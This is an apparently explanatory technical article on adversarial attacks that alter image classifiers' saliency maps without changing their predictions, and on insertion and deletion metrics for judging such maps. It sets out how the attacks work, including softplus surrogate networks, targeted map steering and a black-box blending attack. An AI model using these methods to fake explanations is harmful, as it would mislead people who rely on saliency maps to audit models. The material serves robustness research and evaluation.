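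$$\nabla_x D = H\,\frac{\partial D}{\partial g}$$

where $H$ is the input Hessian. In a ReLU network with logit gradients, $H$ is zero everywhere except at the kinks, as the piecewise linear picture implies. The gradient of $D$ is therefore zero, its sign is zero, and after 300 steps the image is exactly where it began. The map can still change a great deal nearby, as the random noise shows. But it changes in jumps at the kinks, and the derivative at a point between kinks carries no trace of them.

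Maps that multiply the gradient by the pixel value fail in a less obvious way. For input times gradient,

$$\frac{\partial \phi_i}{\partial x_j} = \begin{cases} g_i + x_i H_{ii} & \text{if } i = j \\ x_i H_{ij} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With $H = 0$ the term $g_i$ survives, so the program does move. However, it moves as if the network's gradient were fixed.

For integrated gradients, automatic differentiation can give the wrong derivative. In the earlier example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ with a baseline of 0, the score is exactly 1 for every input above 1, so its derivative at $x = 2$ is zero. Automatic differentiation evaluates the second derivative of $f$ only at the sampled points along the line, finds zero at each, and returns ½.

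Ghorbani et al. and Dombrowski et al. use a stand-in network with the same weights but with softplus in place of every ReLU, so that second derivatives exist. The attacker computes each step on the stand-in, then tests the finished image on the original ReLU network. Both groups found that the perturbations also worked on the original.

The softplus parameter $\beta$ sets up a trade-off. Consider a neuron whose input is 0.2 away from the kink. With $\beta = 10$ its second derivative is about 1.05, which gives the program something to follow. With $\beta = 100$ it is about 0.0000002, because the bend now occupies a much narrower band. But a small $\beta$ makes the stand-in's map a poorer copy of the one under attack. Dombrowski and colleagues deal with this by raising $\beta$ during the attack:

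$$\beta(t) = \beta_0 \left(\frac{\beta_e}{\beta_0}\right)^{t/T}$$

where $t$ is the current step and $T$ the total. They normally went from $\beta_0 = 10$ to $\beta_e = 100$, which puts $\beta$ at about 32 halfway through. For DenseNet-121 they needed 30 to 300, since at lower values the stand-in's map did not resemble the ReLU network's. They report slightly better results with the growing $\beta$ but do not consider it essential.

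### Log-probabilities instead of logits

Mehrpanah and colleagues keep the ReLUs and, as described earlier, differentiate $-\log p_c$ instead of the logit. Inside a linear region, the Hessian of this quantity is

$$H = \sum_k p_k\,(\nabla f_k - m)(\nabla f_k - m)^\top, \qquad m = \sum_k p_k \nabla f_k$$

which measures how widely the logit gradients of the different classes spread around their average. It is zero only if all classes with non-zero probability have the same gradient. The attack can then run on the network as deployed. Mehrpanah and colleagues count this as an advantage over a stand-in, along with a simpler protocol that others can reproduce more easily.

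Their objective is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} \; \left\| \frac{\phi(x)}{\|\phi(x)\|} - \frac{\phi(x+\delta)}{\|\phi(x+\delta)\|} \right\| \;-\; \gamma\,\big\| \log p(x) - \log p(x+\delta) \big\|$$

The first term is the same $2\sin(\alpha/2)$ as in the curvature bound, but $\alpha$ is now the angle between the two maps. The second term, with weight $\gamma = 0.0001$, discourages changes in the log-probabilities of all classes. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, ResNet-50 networks without special regularisation scored 0.61 on average, and ViT-B/16 vision transformers scored 0.11. Without the small second term, those scores correspond to angles of about 35 and 6 degrees.

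Using log-probabilities avoids the zero derivative, but in a ReLU network the derivative still doesn't show where the kinks are, because only the softmax contributes to it. With ten classes, the softmax lets the gradient change along at most nine independent directions in the 150,528-dimensional input space. The program cannot detect a jump in the logit gradients until the image happens to cross it. Replacing ReLU with softplus turns these jumps into gradual changes that the program can follow.

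The softmax's contribution also shrinks as the classifier becomes more confident. With two competing classes, it is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at a confidence of 50 per cent and about 0.01 at 99 per cent. This drop would make a step proportional to the gradient about 25 times shorter, but it doesn't affect a step that uses only the gradient's sign.

A log-probability map differs from the logit map of the same network, so the logit map may still be easy to change even if an attack on the log-probability map fails.

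### Steering the map towards a chosen picture

The targeted attack above concentrates importance in a region, whereas Dombrowski and colleagues specify the score of every pixel. Their loss, given earlier, adds the distance between the saliency map and the target map to a penalty on any change in the network's output. They minimise it by ordinary gradient descent and clamp the pixel values to the valid image range after each step.

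For each run they picked two ImageNet test images at random. They computed the saliency map of one and perturbed the other until its map looked like that one. A photograph of a dog, for example, ended up with the map of a cat. They did this for 100 images per method on VGG-16, with six methods:

- the plain gradient, input times gradient, and integrated gradients
- guided backpropagation, which sets negative components to zero while the gradient passes back through the network
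- layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which hands the output score back layer by layer and divides it among the inputs at each
- pattern attribution, which multiplies the weights by learned patterns before backpropagating.

The manipulated maps closely resembled their targets under all six methods. Dombrowski and colleagues checked this with mean squared error, correlation and structural similarity, which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast. By the same measures, the attacked images were very similar to the originals. The network's output hardly changed. Gradient maps of AlexNet, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 gave comparable results, and the method also worked on LRP maps of a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10.

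This is stronger evidence of control than a drop in overlap, because random noise also changes which pixels rank in the top 1,000 but will not make the map look like a cat. The attack also succeeds on LRP and pattern attribution, which shows that the weakness extends beyond maps that are simply the gradient.

After some tuning, the attack used 1,500 steps at a learning rate of 0.001 for the plain gradient on VGG-16, and 500 steps at 0.005 for integrated gradients. The error between the maps is multiplied by a weight of $10^{11}$ because it is so small. If the scores of 50,176 pixels add up to one, a typical score is about 0.00002 and a typical squared error is somewhere near $10^{-10}$. Without a large weight, the penalty on the output would far outweigh this error.

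The loss has no fixed budget, so comparing these results with those of Ghorbani and colleagues doesn't show which attack is stronger for a given $\varepsilon$.

### An attack that needs no access to the weights

All the attacks described so far backpropagate through the network, so the attacker must have its weights. *EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) describes an attack that needs only the classifier's predictions and saliency maps, which a public service might well return to any user. The attack makes a single change to the image.

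Suppose the classifier sees a dog and its second choice is a cat. The attacker looks through a collection of cat images for the one that the classifier most confidently calls a cat, and asks for its saliency map. From that map the attacker takes the values with the highest positive scores, a fraction $k$ of all the positive ones. At those positions, and only there, the attacker blends a little of the cat image into the dog image:

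$$x'_i = (1-\alpha)\,x_i + \alpha\,\bar{x}_i$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the cat image and $\alpha$ is the strength of the blend. The idea is that faintly adding values that strongly support the rival class to the picture will disturb the explanation. The method doesn't differentiate a saliency map, so zero second derivatives are not a problem.

Pesce and colleagues tested the attack on pre-trained ResNet-18 and ViT-B16 networks, using ImageNet images from 500 classes and three donor images for each. They varied $\alpha$ from 0.03 to 0.15 and $k$ from 1 to 80 per cent, and used added Gaussian noise as a control. They measured the change in a map as the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new scores, divided by the sum of the absolute old scores. The table gives their averages for $\alpha = 0.06$ and $k$ = 20 per cent. It shows absolute changes in confidence for the originally predicted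 class, in percentage points.

| Network | Saliency map | Map change, attack | Map change, noise | Confidence change, attack | Confidence change, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Plain gradient | 68.9% | 58.3% | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| ResNet-18 | Integrated gradients | 71.5% | 63.0% | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| ResNet-18 | DeepLIFT SHAP | 66.9% | 58.1% | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| ViT-B16 | Plain gradient | 84.7% | 49.2% | 2.1 | 0.7 |
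| ViT-B16 | Integrated gradients | 76.8% | 33.1% | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| ViT-B16 | DeepLIFT SHAP | 129.3% | 68.7% | 3.3 | 0.7 |

(DeepLIFT SHAP averages DeepLIFT maps over several reference images.)

The attack clearly beats noise on the transformer, but its advantage on ResNet-18 is modest and disappears for small $k$. With $k$ at 1 per cent, noise changed the integrated gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP maps of ResNet-18 more than the attack did at every value of $\alpha$. For integrated gradients with $\alpha = 0.06$, the figures were 25.1 per cent for noise and 21.8 per cent for the attack. This is awkward because Pesce and colleagues are most interested in small values of $k$, which are the hardest to detect.

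Pesce and colleagues do not rescale the maps before comparing them, so a map that doubled in brightness everywhere would count as a change of 100 per cent even though its pixel ranking stayed the same. A change of 129 per cent therefore can't be converted into a loss of overlap.

The confidence usually changes by less than five points, but strong settings change it more. With $\alpha = 0.15$ and $k$ at 80 per cent, the average change for integrated gradients on ResNet-18 was 15.9 points. The published procedure does not reject images whose label has flipped, although an attacker who can query the predictions could easily add that check.

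Two further tests on CIFAR-10 support the choice of donor image. Images from the runner-up class changed the maps at least as much as images from any other class, and the highest-confidence donors did better than those ranked 95th to 100th by confidence.

Pesce and colleagues do not compare their attack with an iterative one, but the budgets can be roughly compared. Blending at strength $\alpha$ changes a value on the scale from 0 to 255 by at most $255\alpha$. This is 7.65 at $\alpha = 0.03$, just inside the budget of 8 that Ghorbani and colleagues used, and 15.3 at $\alpha = 0.06$. The single-step attack gets no feedback, so it can't adjust if the first step does little, and it can't target a particular map. An iterative attack with access to the weights would probably do more damage within the same budget, but many more people could carry out the single-step attack.

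### What a failed attack shows

An attack searches for the worst permissible perturbation and usually finds something less bad. If $D_{\text{found}}$ is the change it achieves and $D_{\max}$ the largest change that exists within the budget, then

$$D_{\text{found}} \le D_{\max}$$

and nothing in the attack reveals the size of the gap. A successful attack proves that the map is fragile, since anyone can inspect the perturbed image. A failed attack may mean that the map is robust or that the search was poor.

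The ReLU problem is the extreme case. Someone who ran the top-k attack on logit gradients without the softplus substitute would find no change after 300 steps and could report a perfectly stable map. The random-sign control would reveal the mistake. On SqueezeNet with $\varepsilon = 8$, random noise alone cuts the top-1,000 overlap below 30 per cent, so an attack that leaves 60 per cent intact is weaker than noise. Any study that reports robustness should include this comparison, which takes very little compute.

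An attack may be weaker than its budget suggests if its steps are too few or too small. Ten steps of 0.5 can't move any value by more than 5, so they can't use a nominal budget of 8. Mehrpanah and colleagues use ten steps of size 0.01 and a radius of 1 on standardised inputs. If each step has an L2 length of 0.01, the attack covers at most a tenth of the radius. If 0.01 is instead the change to each value, a single signed step on a 224 × 224 colour image has length 3.9 and lands well outside the radius. A report therefore has to give the step rule too, because the same step size and radius can describe an attack that uses little of its budget or one that reaches the limit on the first step.

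The starting point matters because the objective has many local maxima. The published algorithm of Ghorbani and colleagues runs once, from the original image, and stops after 300 steps. Also starting from several random points within the budget and keeping the worst result can raise $D_{\text{found}}$ but not lower it. If five restarts give similar results, that is some evidence, but not proof, that $D_{\text{found}}$ is close to the true maximum.

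Attacks with the same name can have different settings. *DANCE* (2020), which proposes a way to make saliency maps more stable, tests it against the three attacks of Ghorbani and colleagues. It sets $k = 5000$ for the top-k attack and uses the bottom-right 4 × 4 pixels as the target region for the targeted attack. Concentrating importance in 16 pixels in a corner is quite a different task from moving it to a cloud in the image, but both are called targeted attacks.

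Attack strength matters most when comparing a defended map with an undefended one. Dombrowski and colleagues attacked the plain gradient map with 1,500 steps at a learning rate of 0.001, but attacked a smoothed version of it with 500 steps at 0.00025. The perturbations against smoothed maps were about as large as the others or somewhat larger, which is some evidence that the smoothed map did not hold up merely because the attack on it was gentler. Longer runs against the smoothed map would have settled this question.

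Mehrpanah and colleagues hold their attack settings constant and note that the absolute values may vary with the configuration while the trends stay consistent. Constant settings are necessary for a fair comparison but not sufficient, because the same ten steps may work better on one network than on another. Rankings can also depend on the attack. In Mehrpanah and colleagues' test, the transformer's maps changed much less than the ResNet's, whereas Pesce and colleagues found the transformer more vulnerable. The two studies use different networks, data, budgets and measures of change, so their results don't contradict each other, but neither supports a general claim that transformers have more robust or more fragile saliency maps.

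## How does the insertion metric score a saliency map?

The insertion metric tests whether a saliency map picks out pixels that matter to the classifier. The comparisons so far can't show this, because they measure only how far one map has moved from another. The metric starts from a blurred copy of the image, restores the original pixels from most to least salient, and tracks how quickly the classifier's confidence rises. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018), a paper mainly about a new way of making saliency maps, introduced the metric and credited earlier work by Fong and Vedaldi for the idea.

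### The algorithm

The procedure needs an image, a saliency map, a class to track and a batch size $N$.

1. Sort the pixels from the highest saliency score to the lowest.
2. Blur the image heavily. This is the base image.
3. Run the classifier on the base image and record its confidence in the class.
4. Copy the next $N$ pixels in the ranking from the original image to the same positions in the blurred one.
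5. Run the classifier on the result and record its confidence again.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the whole original image is back.
7. Plot confidence against the fraction of pixels restored, and take the area under the curve.

The plot is the insertion curve and the area is the insertion score. Let $q_k$ be the confidence after $k$ batches and $a_k$ the fraction of pixels restored by then, so that $a_0 = 0$ and $a_n = 1$. The trapezoid rule joins neighbouring points with straight lines and adds up the area below them:

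$$\text{insertion score} = \sum_{k=1}^{n} (a_k - a_{k-1})\,\frac{q_{k-1} + q_k}{2}$$

A higher score is better, because it means that the top-ranked pixels restored the confidence early.

For an invented example, divide an image into four patches, A, B, C and D, which the saliency map ranks in that order. With no patch restored, the classifier's confidence is 0.10. It rises to 0.60 when A is back, then to 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90 as B, C and D follow. Each patch is a quarter of the image, so the score is

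$$0.25\left(\frac{0.10+0.60}{2}+\frac{0.60+0.80}{2}+\frac{0.80+0.85}{2}+\frac{0.85+0.90}{2}\right) = 0.6875$$

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, write the same quantity as a weighted average of the recorded confidences, which is easier to interpret. With equal batches, the first and last confidences get half the weight of the others. In the example, the classifier's average confidence during the restoration was about 69 per cent. A different map could change only the three middle values, because the first (0.10) is recorded with none of the image visible and the last (0.90) with all of it visible.

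The first step of the insertion pseudocode in *RISE* seems to contain a mistake. Before inserting any pixels, it records the confidence on the original image instead of the blurred one. Following the pseudocode literally would raise the score in the example from 0.6875 to 0.7875. With 100 batches, the increase would be only 0.004.

### Why the canvas is blurred

Petsiuk and colleagues used a blurred canvas because they worried that inserting pixels into a plain black or grey one would create evidence for classes unrelated to the picture. For instance, if the restored region is oval, its sharp outline against the plain background may lead the classifier to classify the image as a balloon. A blurred canvas has few fine details of its own, and the edges between restored and unrestored regions are much softer.

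They also noted that the blurred canvas gave higher scores for every method they compared. That is a weaker reason for choosing it, since a canvas that raises all the scores isn't necessarily better for telling good maps from bad ones. Blurring also doesn't always raise scores. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025) tested both canvases on a transformer they had designed to produce its own saliency maps. On a dataset of car photographs, those maps scored 0.66 with a canvas of zeros and 0.61 with a blurred one.

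### Deletion

The deletion metric reverses this process by starting from the original image and removing pixels from most to least salient. The score is the area under the confidence curve. A lower score is better, because removing the pixels that matter should make the model's confidence drop quickly.

Petsiuk and colleagues set deleted pixels to a constant value instead of blurring them. Blurring a small region removes little information, since a good classifier can often fill in the details from the surroundings and the coarse colours that remain.

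If both metrics used the same base image, deletion would equal insertion with the ranking reversed. Deleting A, then B, then C leaves BCD, then CD, then D. Inserting D, then C, then B produces the same three images in the opposite order, so the area is the same. Deletion therefore tests how confident the classifier remains without the top-ranked pixels, while insertion tests how confident it becomes with only those pixels. If a photograph shows two dogs and either one is enough for the classifier, a map that ranks one dog first scores well on insertion, but deleting that dog hardly lowers the confidence.

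The two tests can also disagree about which map is better. Shanklin and colleagues construct a case in which a model with four input features gives the full input a score of 20. One explanation ranks features 2 and 3 highest, and another ranks 3 and 4 highest. Keeping only the top two features leaves a score of 7 for the first explanation and 6 for the second, so the first does better. Deleting the top two leaves 5 for the first and 1 for the second, so the second does better.

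Images show a similar pattern. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) varied the coarseness of one method's maps on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Deletion scores improved as the maps became sharper, and insertion scores improved as they became more spread out. Some papers report the insertion score minus the deletion score, including *Negative Flux Aggregation to Estimate Feature Attributions* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2023) and *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026). The difference is convenient for ranking methods, but it doesn't show which of the two scores changed.

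### Choices that change the number

An insertion score depends on the base image, the batch size, the pixel-ranking method, the class, the choice between confidence and logit, and any normalisation. Two papers can both report "the insertion score" but differ in all of these choices.

The base image affects both the scores and the gaps between methods. On the car photographs, Jeanneret and colleagues compared their transformer's own maps with Grad-CAM and with maps made from its attention weights. The three scored 0.66, 0.57 and 0.49 with a base image of zeros, and 0.61, 0.56 and 0.52 with a blurred one, so the gap between best and worst fell from 0.17 to 0.09. Blurs also differ in strength. *FRInGe* (2026) averages over a square about a tenth as wide as the image, whereas Li and colleagues use a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 20. Li and colleagues also run the test with a black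 base image and report the mean of the two results. *RISE* used a blurred base image, although Li and colleagues describe the black one as the original version of the metric.

Restoring pixels in larger batches saves computing time but discards more of the map's ranking, because the order within a batch doesn't affect the score. Restoring a 224 × 224 image one pixel at a time would take 50,176 steps, each requiring a run of the classifier. *IDGI* (Yang, Wang and Bilgic, 2023) restores 5 per cent of the pixels per step, and *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) restores 1.8 per cent. In the four-patch example, restoring two patches at a time gives confidences of 0.10, 0.80 and 0.90 and a score of 0.65, which would be the same if the map had ranked B above A. With all four patches in a single batch, every map would score 0.50.

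Pixels in a map with negative scores can be ranked by score or by absolute value. If three pixels score 0.5, 0.2 and −0.4, the third ranks last by score but second by absolute value. The developers of Xplique, a software library for explanation methods, advise against taking absolute values before computing insertion or deletion. *FRInGe* takes them, giving each pixel the largest absolute value among its three colour channels. If a negative score means evidence against the class, restoring that pixel early could keep the model's confidence low, so Xplique's advice makes sense for signed maps. It doesn't apply to the plain gradient map of Simonyan and colleagues, which already consists of absolute values.

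Ties between pixels can also affect the score, because a sorting program usually puts tied pixels in the order it stores them, which favours the top left corner of the image. Grad-CAM is prone to ties because its ReLU sets every negative value to zero. Jeanneret and colleagues add a little random noise to the map to break ties.

The tracked class should be the one the map explains, normally the class predicted for the original image, and it has to stay fixed throughout the test. The classifier may confidently label a blurred photograph of a dog as a cloud, and following the top class at each step would then start the curve near 1. Tracking the correct label causes a different problem when the classifier misclassifies the original image, because the map then explains the incorrect class. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by testing only correctly classified images.

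Most studies record the softmax confidence, but some, such as *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025), describe the metric using the logit. The two can change differently as the same patches are restored. Suppose the example has only two classes and the other class's logit stays at 0. The tracked class's logit is then $\ln\big(q/(1-q)\big)$, which rises from −2.20 through 0.41, 1.39 and 1.73 to 2.20. Patches C and D each add 0.05 to the confidence, but C adds 0.35 to the logit and D adds 0.46. The area under the logit curve is 0.88, which is not comparable with the 0.6875 under the confidence curve because logits have no fixed range. If the other classes' logits can also change, the tracked class's logit could rise while its confidence falls.

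### Normalised insertion

A classifier that is only 90 per cent confident in the complete image can't be expected to reach 100 per cent on part of it. Normalised insertion allows for this by dividing the curve by the confidence on the full image. In the four-patch example, this gives

$$\frac{0.6875}{0.90} = 0.764$$

Other papers normalise differently. *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* (Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère, 2022) divides by the highest confidence anywhere on the curve. This gives the same result here, but the result would be lower if the confidence had peaked before the last patch was inserted. Jeanneret and colleagues rescale the average curve over all their test images so that its lowest point is 0 and its highest is 1. Applying this to the example gives $(0.6875 - 0.10)/(0.90 - 0.10) = 0.734$. *FRInGe* also rescales by a difference in confidence,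 and clips values to the range from 0 to 1.

Yang and colleagues published scores for 11 networks, both raw and divided by the full-image confidence. They used a black canvas and between 33,000 and 39,000 ImageNet images per network. The table gives some of their results.

| Network | Integrated gradients, raw | Integrated gradients, normalised | Plain gradient, raw | Plain gradient, normalised |
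|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50V2 | 0.338 | 0.353 | 0.219 | 0.229 |
| Xception | 0.334 | 0.387 | 0.215 | 0.251 |
| ResNet101V2 | 0.377 | 0.389 | 0.248 | 0.256 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.348 | 0.389 | 0.214 | 0.240 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.203 | 0.248 | 0.129 | 0.160 |

Normalisation changes how networks compare with each other. For integrated gradients, Xception goes from just behind ResNet50V2 to clearly ahead, and InceptionV3 catches up with ResNet101V2. But normalisation barely changes how methods compare on the same network. Across all 11 networks and the seven methods that Yang and colleagues tested, it broke one tie and otherwise left the order of the methods unchanged. A study that compares saliency methods on one classifier can therefore use either version, while a study that compares classifiers should report both.

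The plain gradient had the lowest score of the seven methods on every network. Its raw scores ranged from 0.129 to 0.248, so an attack could lower them much less than it could lower a score of 0.7.

### The original comparison

Petsiuk and colleagues built the insertion metric to evaluate RISE, which makes a saliency map using only the classifier's inputs and outputs. RISE applies thousands of random masks to the image, one at a time, and records the classifier's confidence for each masked image. It then averages the masks, weighting each by the corresponding confidence. A pixel scores highly if the confidence tends to be high when that pixel is visible.

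On ImageNet with a ResNet50, RISE scored 0.727 on insertion. LIME, which also probes the classifier with altered images, scored 0.694. Grad-CAM scored 0.677, and a method that slides a grey square across the image scored 0.662. RISE also had the best deletion score, and the best scores on both metrics with a second network, VGG16.

The similarity between RISE and the insertion metric helps explain this result. Both depend on the classifier's confidence when given only part of an image, so a method that ranks pixels by that confidence has an advantage over one that ranks them by gradients. Gomez and colleagues later found a different order on photographs of birds, again with a ResNet50. Score-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, scored 0.27, RISE 0.18 and Grad-CAM 0.16. Grad-CAM's drop from 0.677 to 0.16 also shows that insertion scores mean little outside their dataset and settings. A random ranking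 of the same pixels is a more useful reference, and Sarpong and Commey include one in their description of the metric.

### What the score tests, and what it ignores

Insertion tests whether the top-ranked pixels are sufficient to restore the classifier's response. Shanklin and colleagues discuss a simpler measure of sufficiency from text classification, which keeps only the words that an explanation selects and records how far the model's confidence falls. Insertion makes a similar measurement for selections of every size and averages the results. In the four-patch example, the average shortfall from the full-image confidence is $0.90 - 0.6875 = 0.2125$.

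The size of the saliency values does not affect the score, because the algorithm uses them only to sort the pixels. Maps with values of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 and of 0.94, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 both score 0.6875 in the example, though the second would look like a single bright patch. Gomez and colleagues demonstrated this on a real image by stretching the values of one map without changing their order, producing four maps that looked quite different but had identical insertion scores. An explanation attack that made a map much more or less concentrated without reordering the pixels would not change the score.

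To fill this gap, they proposed measuring the correlation between each region's saliency value and the rise in confidence when that region is restored. For five saliency methods on the bird photographs, the correlation was between −0.12 and −0.04. A region's saliency value therefore gave almost no indication of how much restoring it would raise confidence, even when the ranking as a whole had a reasonable insertion score.

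The insertion score doesn't depend on human judgement, which Petsiuk and colleagues regard as an advantage. Suppose a classifier recognises a car partly from the road beneath it. Comparing the map with a box drawn around the car would lower the map's score for highlighting the road, even though the road influenced the decision, whereas insertion would raise it. Similarly, if the classifier relies on the watermarks in Jyoti and colleagues' lung X-ray example, a map that highlights them should score well.

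## What do the adversarial and non-adversarial insertion scores show together?

Together, the two scores show whether an attack has pushed important pixels down the saliency map's ranking. The non-adversarial insertion score measures how quickly the classifier's confidence recovers as pixels are inserted in the order of the original ranking. The adversarial score measures the same thing using the ranking from the attacked image. If it is much lower, the attack has displaced pixels that the classifier relies on. Either score alone can mislead, since a map may keep its score under attack only because the score was already poor.

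### Two rankings of the same pixels

Joo, Jeong and colleagues (2022) proposed the adversarial version, Adv-Insertion, in *Towards More Robust Interpretation via Local Gradient Alignment*. The non-adversarial test starts from a black image and restores the original image's values in the order given by its saliency map. Adv-Insertion uses the order from the attacked image's map instead. This is the only difference the paper describes, so both tests restore values from the original image.

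A little notation helps here, because the map and the pixels can come from different images. Let $b$ be the base image, and let $m_k^z$ be a mask that is 1 at the positions in the first $k$ batches of image $z$'s ranking and 0 elsewhere. If the restored pixels come from image $u$, the confidence after $k$ batches is

$$q_k = p_c\big(m_k^z \odot u + (1 - m_k^z) \odot b\big)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two arrays entry by entry. Write $\mathrm{Ins}(z, u)$ for the area under the resulting curve. The non-adversarial insertion score is then $\mathrm{Ins}(x, x)$ and the adversarial one is $\mathrm{Ins}(x', x)$. Both curves start at the base image and end at the complete original image, so any difference between them comes from the order in between.

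In the earlier four-patch example, the original map ranks the patches A, B, C, D and scores 0.6875. The table adds two possible results of an attack. The base image gives a confidence of 0.10 in every case.

| Ranking | One patch | Two patches | Three patches | All four | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D (original) | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.6875 |
| D, C, B, A (attacked) | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.3175 |
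| B, A, C, D (attacked) | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.6750 |

The reversed ranking costs 0.37, because the classifier has to wait until the end for patch A. Swapping A and B costs only 0.0125. Both attacks replaced the top-ranked patch, so someone who looked only at the brightest spot in each map would call them equally successful. (B alone gives 0.55, while B with C and D gives 0.45. Confidence can fall when more of the image comes back, for instance because the new patches contain evidence for another class.)

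Joo and colleagues record the confidence at 21 points, from 0 to 100 per cent of the image in steps of 5, and average them instead of taking the trapezoid area. The two endpoints cancel when one score is subtracted from the other, so every drop is 20/21 of what the trapezoid rule would give. They also define the mask over individual input values, so the red, green and blue values of one pixel can be inserted at different steps. Both choices are harmless as long as both scores use them.

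### Which image should supply the pixels?

The insertion score can depend on whether the pixels come from the original or the attacked image, even though the two look the same. An explanation attack keeps the prediction constant only for the complete image. Its constraint doesn't cover the partially restored images along the insertion curve, and a network can be sensitive to a small perturbation in those images.

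Taking everything from the attacked image gives $\mathrm{Ins}(x', x')$. This is the only score available to somebody who has received an attacked image and never saw the original. It mixes two changes, however, because both the ranking and the pixels are different. The control is $\mathrm{Ins}(x, x')$, which restores attacked pixels in the original order. Adding and subtracting it splits the total change:

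$$\mathrm{Ins}(x,x) - \mathrm{Ins}(x',x') = \underbrace{\mathrm{Ins}(x,x) - \mathrm{Ins}(x,x')}_{\text{pixel effect}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Ins}(x,x') - \mathrm{Ins}(x',x')}_{\text{ranking effect}}$$

Suppose that the attack in the example reversed the ranking, and that the attacked pixels give these confidences (the base image is unchanged):

- In the original order A, B, C, D: 0.55, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.86, for a score of 0.645.
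- In the attacked order D, C, B, A: 0.14, 0.25, 0.45 and 0.86, for a score of 0.33.

The total drop is $0.6875 - 0.33 = 0.3575$. Of this, 0.0425 is the pixel effect and 0.315 is the ranking effect.

One could also change the ranking first and the pixels afterwards:

$$\mathrm{Ins}(x,x) - \mathrm{Ins}(x',x') = \big[\mathrm{Ins}(x,x) - \mathrm{Ins}(x',x)\big] + \big[\mathrm{Ins}(x',x) - \mathrm{Ins}(x',x')\big]$$

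Now the ranking effect is 0.37 and the pixel effect is −0.0125. The two splits have the same total but divide it differently, because the attacked pixels lower the score in one order and raise it slightly in the other. The ranking effect is therefore defined only when we specify which image's pixels are used. Averaging the two splits gives 0.3425 for the ranking and 0.015 for the pixels, which is a fair summary when the splits are close. If they are far apart, the report should include all four scores.

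$\mathrm{Ins}(x', x)$ is the better measure of damage to the map because it keeps the pixels fixed, so the drop comes only from the change in ranking. $\mathrm{Ins}(x', x')$ helps show whether the map or the network is at fault. If $\mathrm{Ins}(x', x)$ is low and $\mathrm{Ins}(x', x')$ is high, the attacked map ranks the attacked image's pixels well. It reflects what the classifier responds to in that image, and the perturbation has changed what that is. If both are low, the attacked map ranks even the attacked image's pixels poorly, which makes it much harder to defend.

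### What Joo and colleagues measured

Joo and colleagues compared 14 networks. Six are versions of a small three-layer convolutional network, which they call LeNet, and eight are versions of ResNet-18. The LeNets and four of the ResNets were trained on CIFAR-10, and the other four ResNets on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Within each group, the networks differ only in how they were trained. The training methods are ordinary training, two earlier methods for stabilising saliency maps (ATEX and IGA), a penalty on input curvature, a penalty on the distance between the gradients at an image and at a noisy copy of it, and their proposed method, which also penalises the angle between those gradients.

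Their attack takes 100 steps towards a target map, as in the attack of Dombrowski and colleagues, but stays within a fixed L-infinity budget of 4/255 for LeNet and 2/255 for ResNet-18. The target is a picture of a frame, which they chose because it overlaps as little as possible with the object. The table gives their scores for the plain gradient map as percentages, with the drop calculated from them.

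| Network and data | Training | Non-adversarial | Adversarial | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 35.5 | 29.1 | 6.4 |
| | ATEX | 35.0 | 28.9 | 6.1 |
| | IGA | 37.9 | 34.0 | 3.9 |
| | Curvature penalty | 37.6 | 31.7 | 5.9 |
| | Distance penalty | 41.1 | 33.4 | 7.7 |
| | Distance and angle penalty | 43.3 | 35.8 | 7.5 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 40.8 | 31.7 | 9.1 |
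| | Curvature penalty | 46.6 | 38.3 | 8.3 |
| | Distance penalty | 49.3 | 43.3 | 6.0 |
| | Distance and angle penalty | 53.4 | 48.9 | 4.5 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet100 | Ordinary | 39.8 | 29.8 | 10.0 |
| | Curvature penalty | 42.4 | 33.6 | 8.8 |
| | Distance penalty | 44.2 | 35.4 | 8.8 |
| | Distance and angle penalty | 45.2 | 37.0 | 8.2 |

The adversarial score is lower in every row. It is also lower for the other three maps tested: input times gradient, guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Across all 56 pairs of averages, the drop ranges from 0.8 to 15.1 points.

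The LeNet rows show why the drop between the two scores can't replace the scores themselves. The network trained with the distance and angle penalty has the highest adversarial score, 35.8, which is slightly above even the ordinary network's score before any attack (35.5). Yet its drop of 7.5 is larger than the ordinary network's 6.4, so judged by the drop alone, this training made robustness worse. IGA has by far the smallest drop, but its adversarial score is 1.8 points lower than the penalty network's.

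Which of these models is most robust depends on what someone wants from the map. Someone who has to act on a map that may have been attacked should look at the adversarial score rather than the drop. A researcher who wants to know how much an attacker can change should look at the drop, preferably as a share of the starting score. The ordinary LeNet loses 18 per cent of its starting score and the LeNet with both penalties loses 17 per cent, so the attack did about the same relative damage to each.

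On ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10, the network trained with the distance and angle penalty has both the highest adversarial score and the smallest drop under attack. Joo and colleagues note that its attacked maps score about as well (48.9) as the unattacked maps of the network trained with only the distance penalty (49.3).

But each row is a different network, and a network that is more confident on partly restored images will score higher with any ranking. *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (2022) recommends against using insertion to compare models whose confidence differs. This problem affects the drop less than it affects the scores, because both terms of the drop come from the same network.

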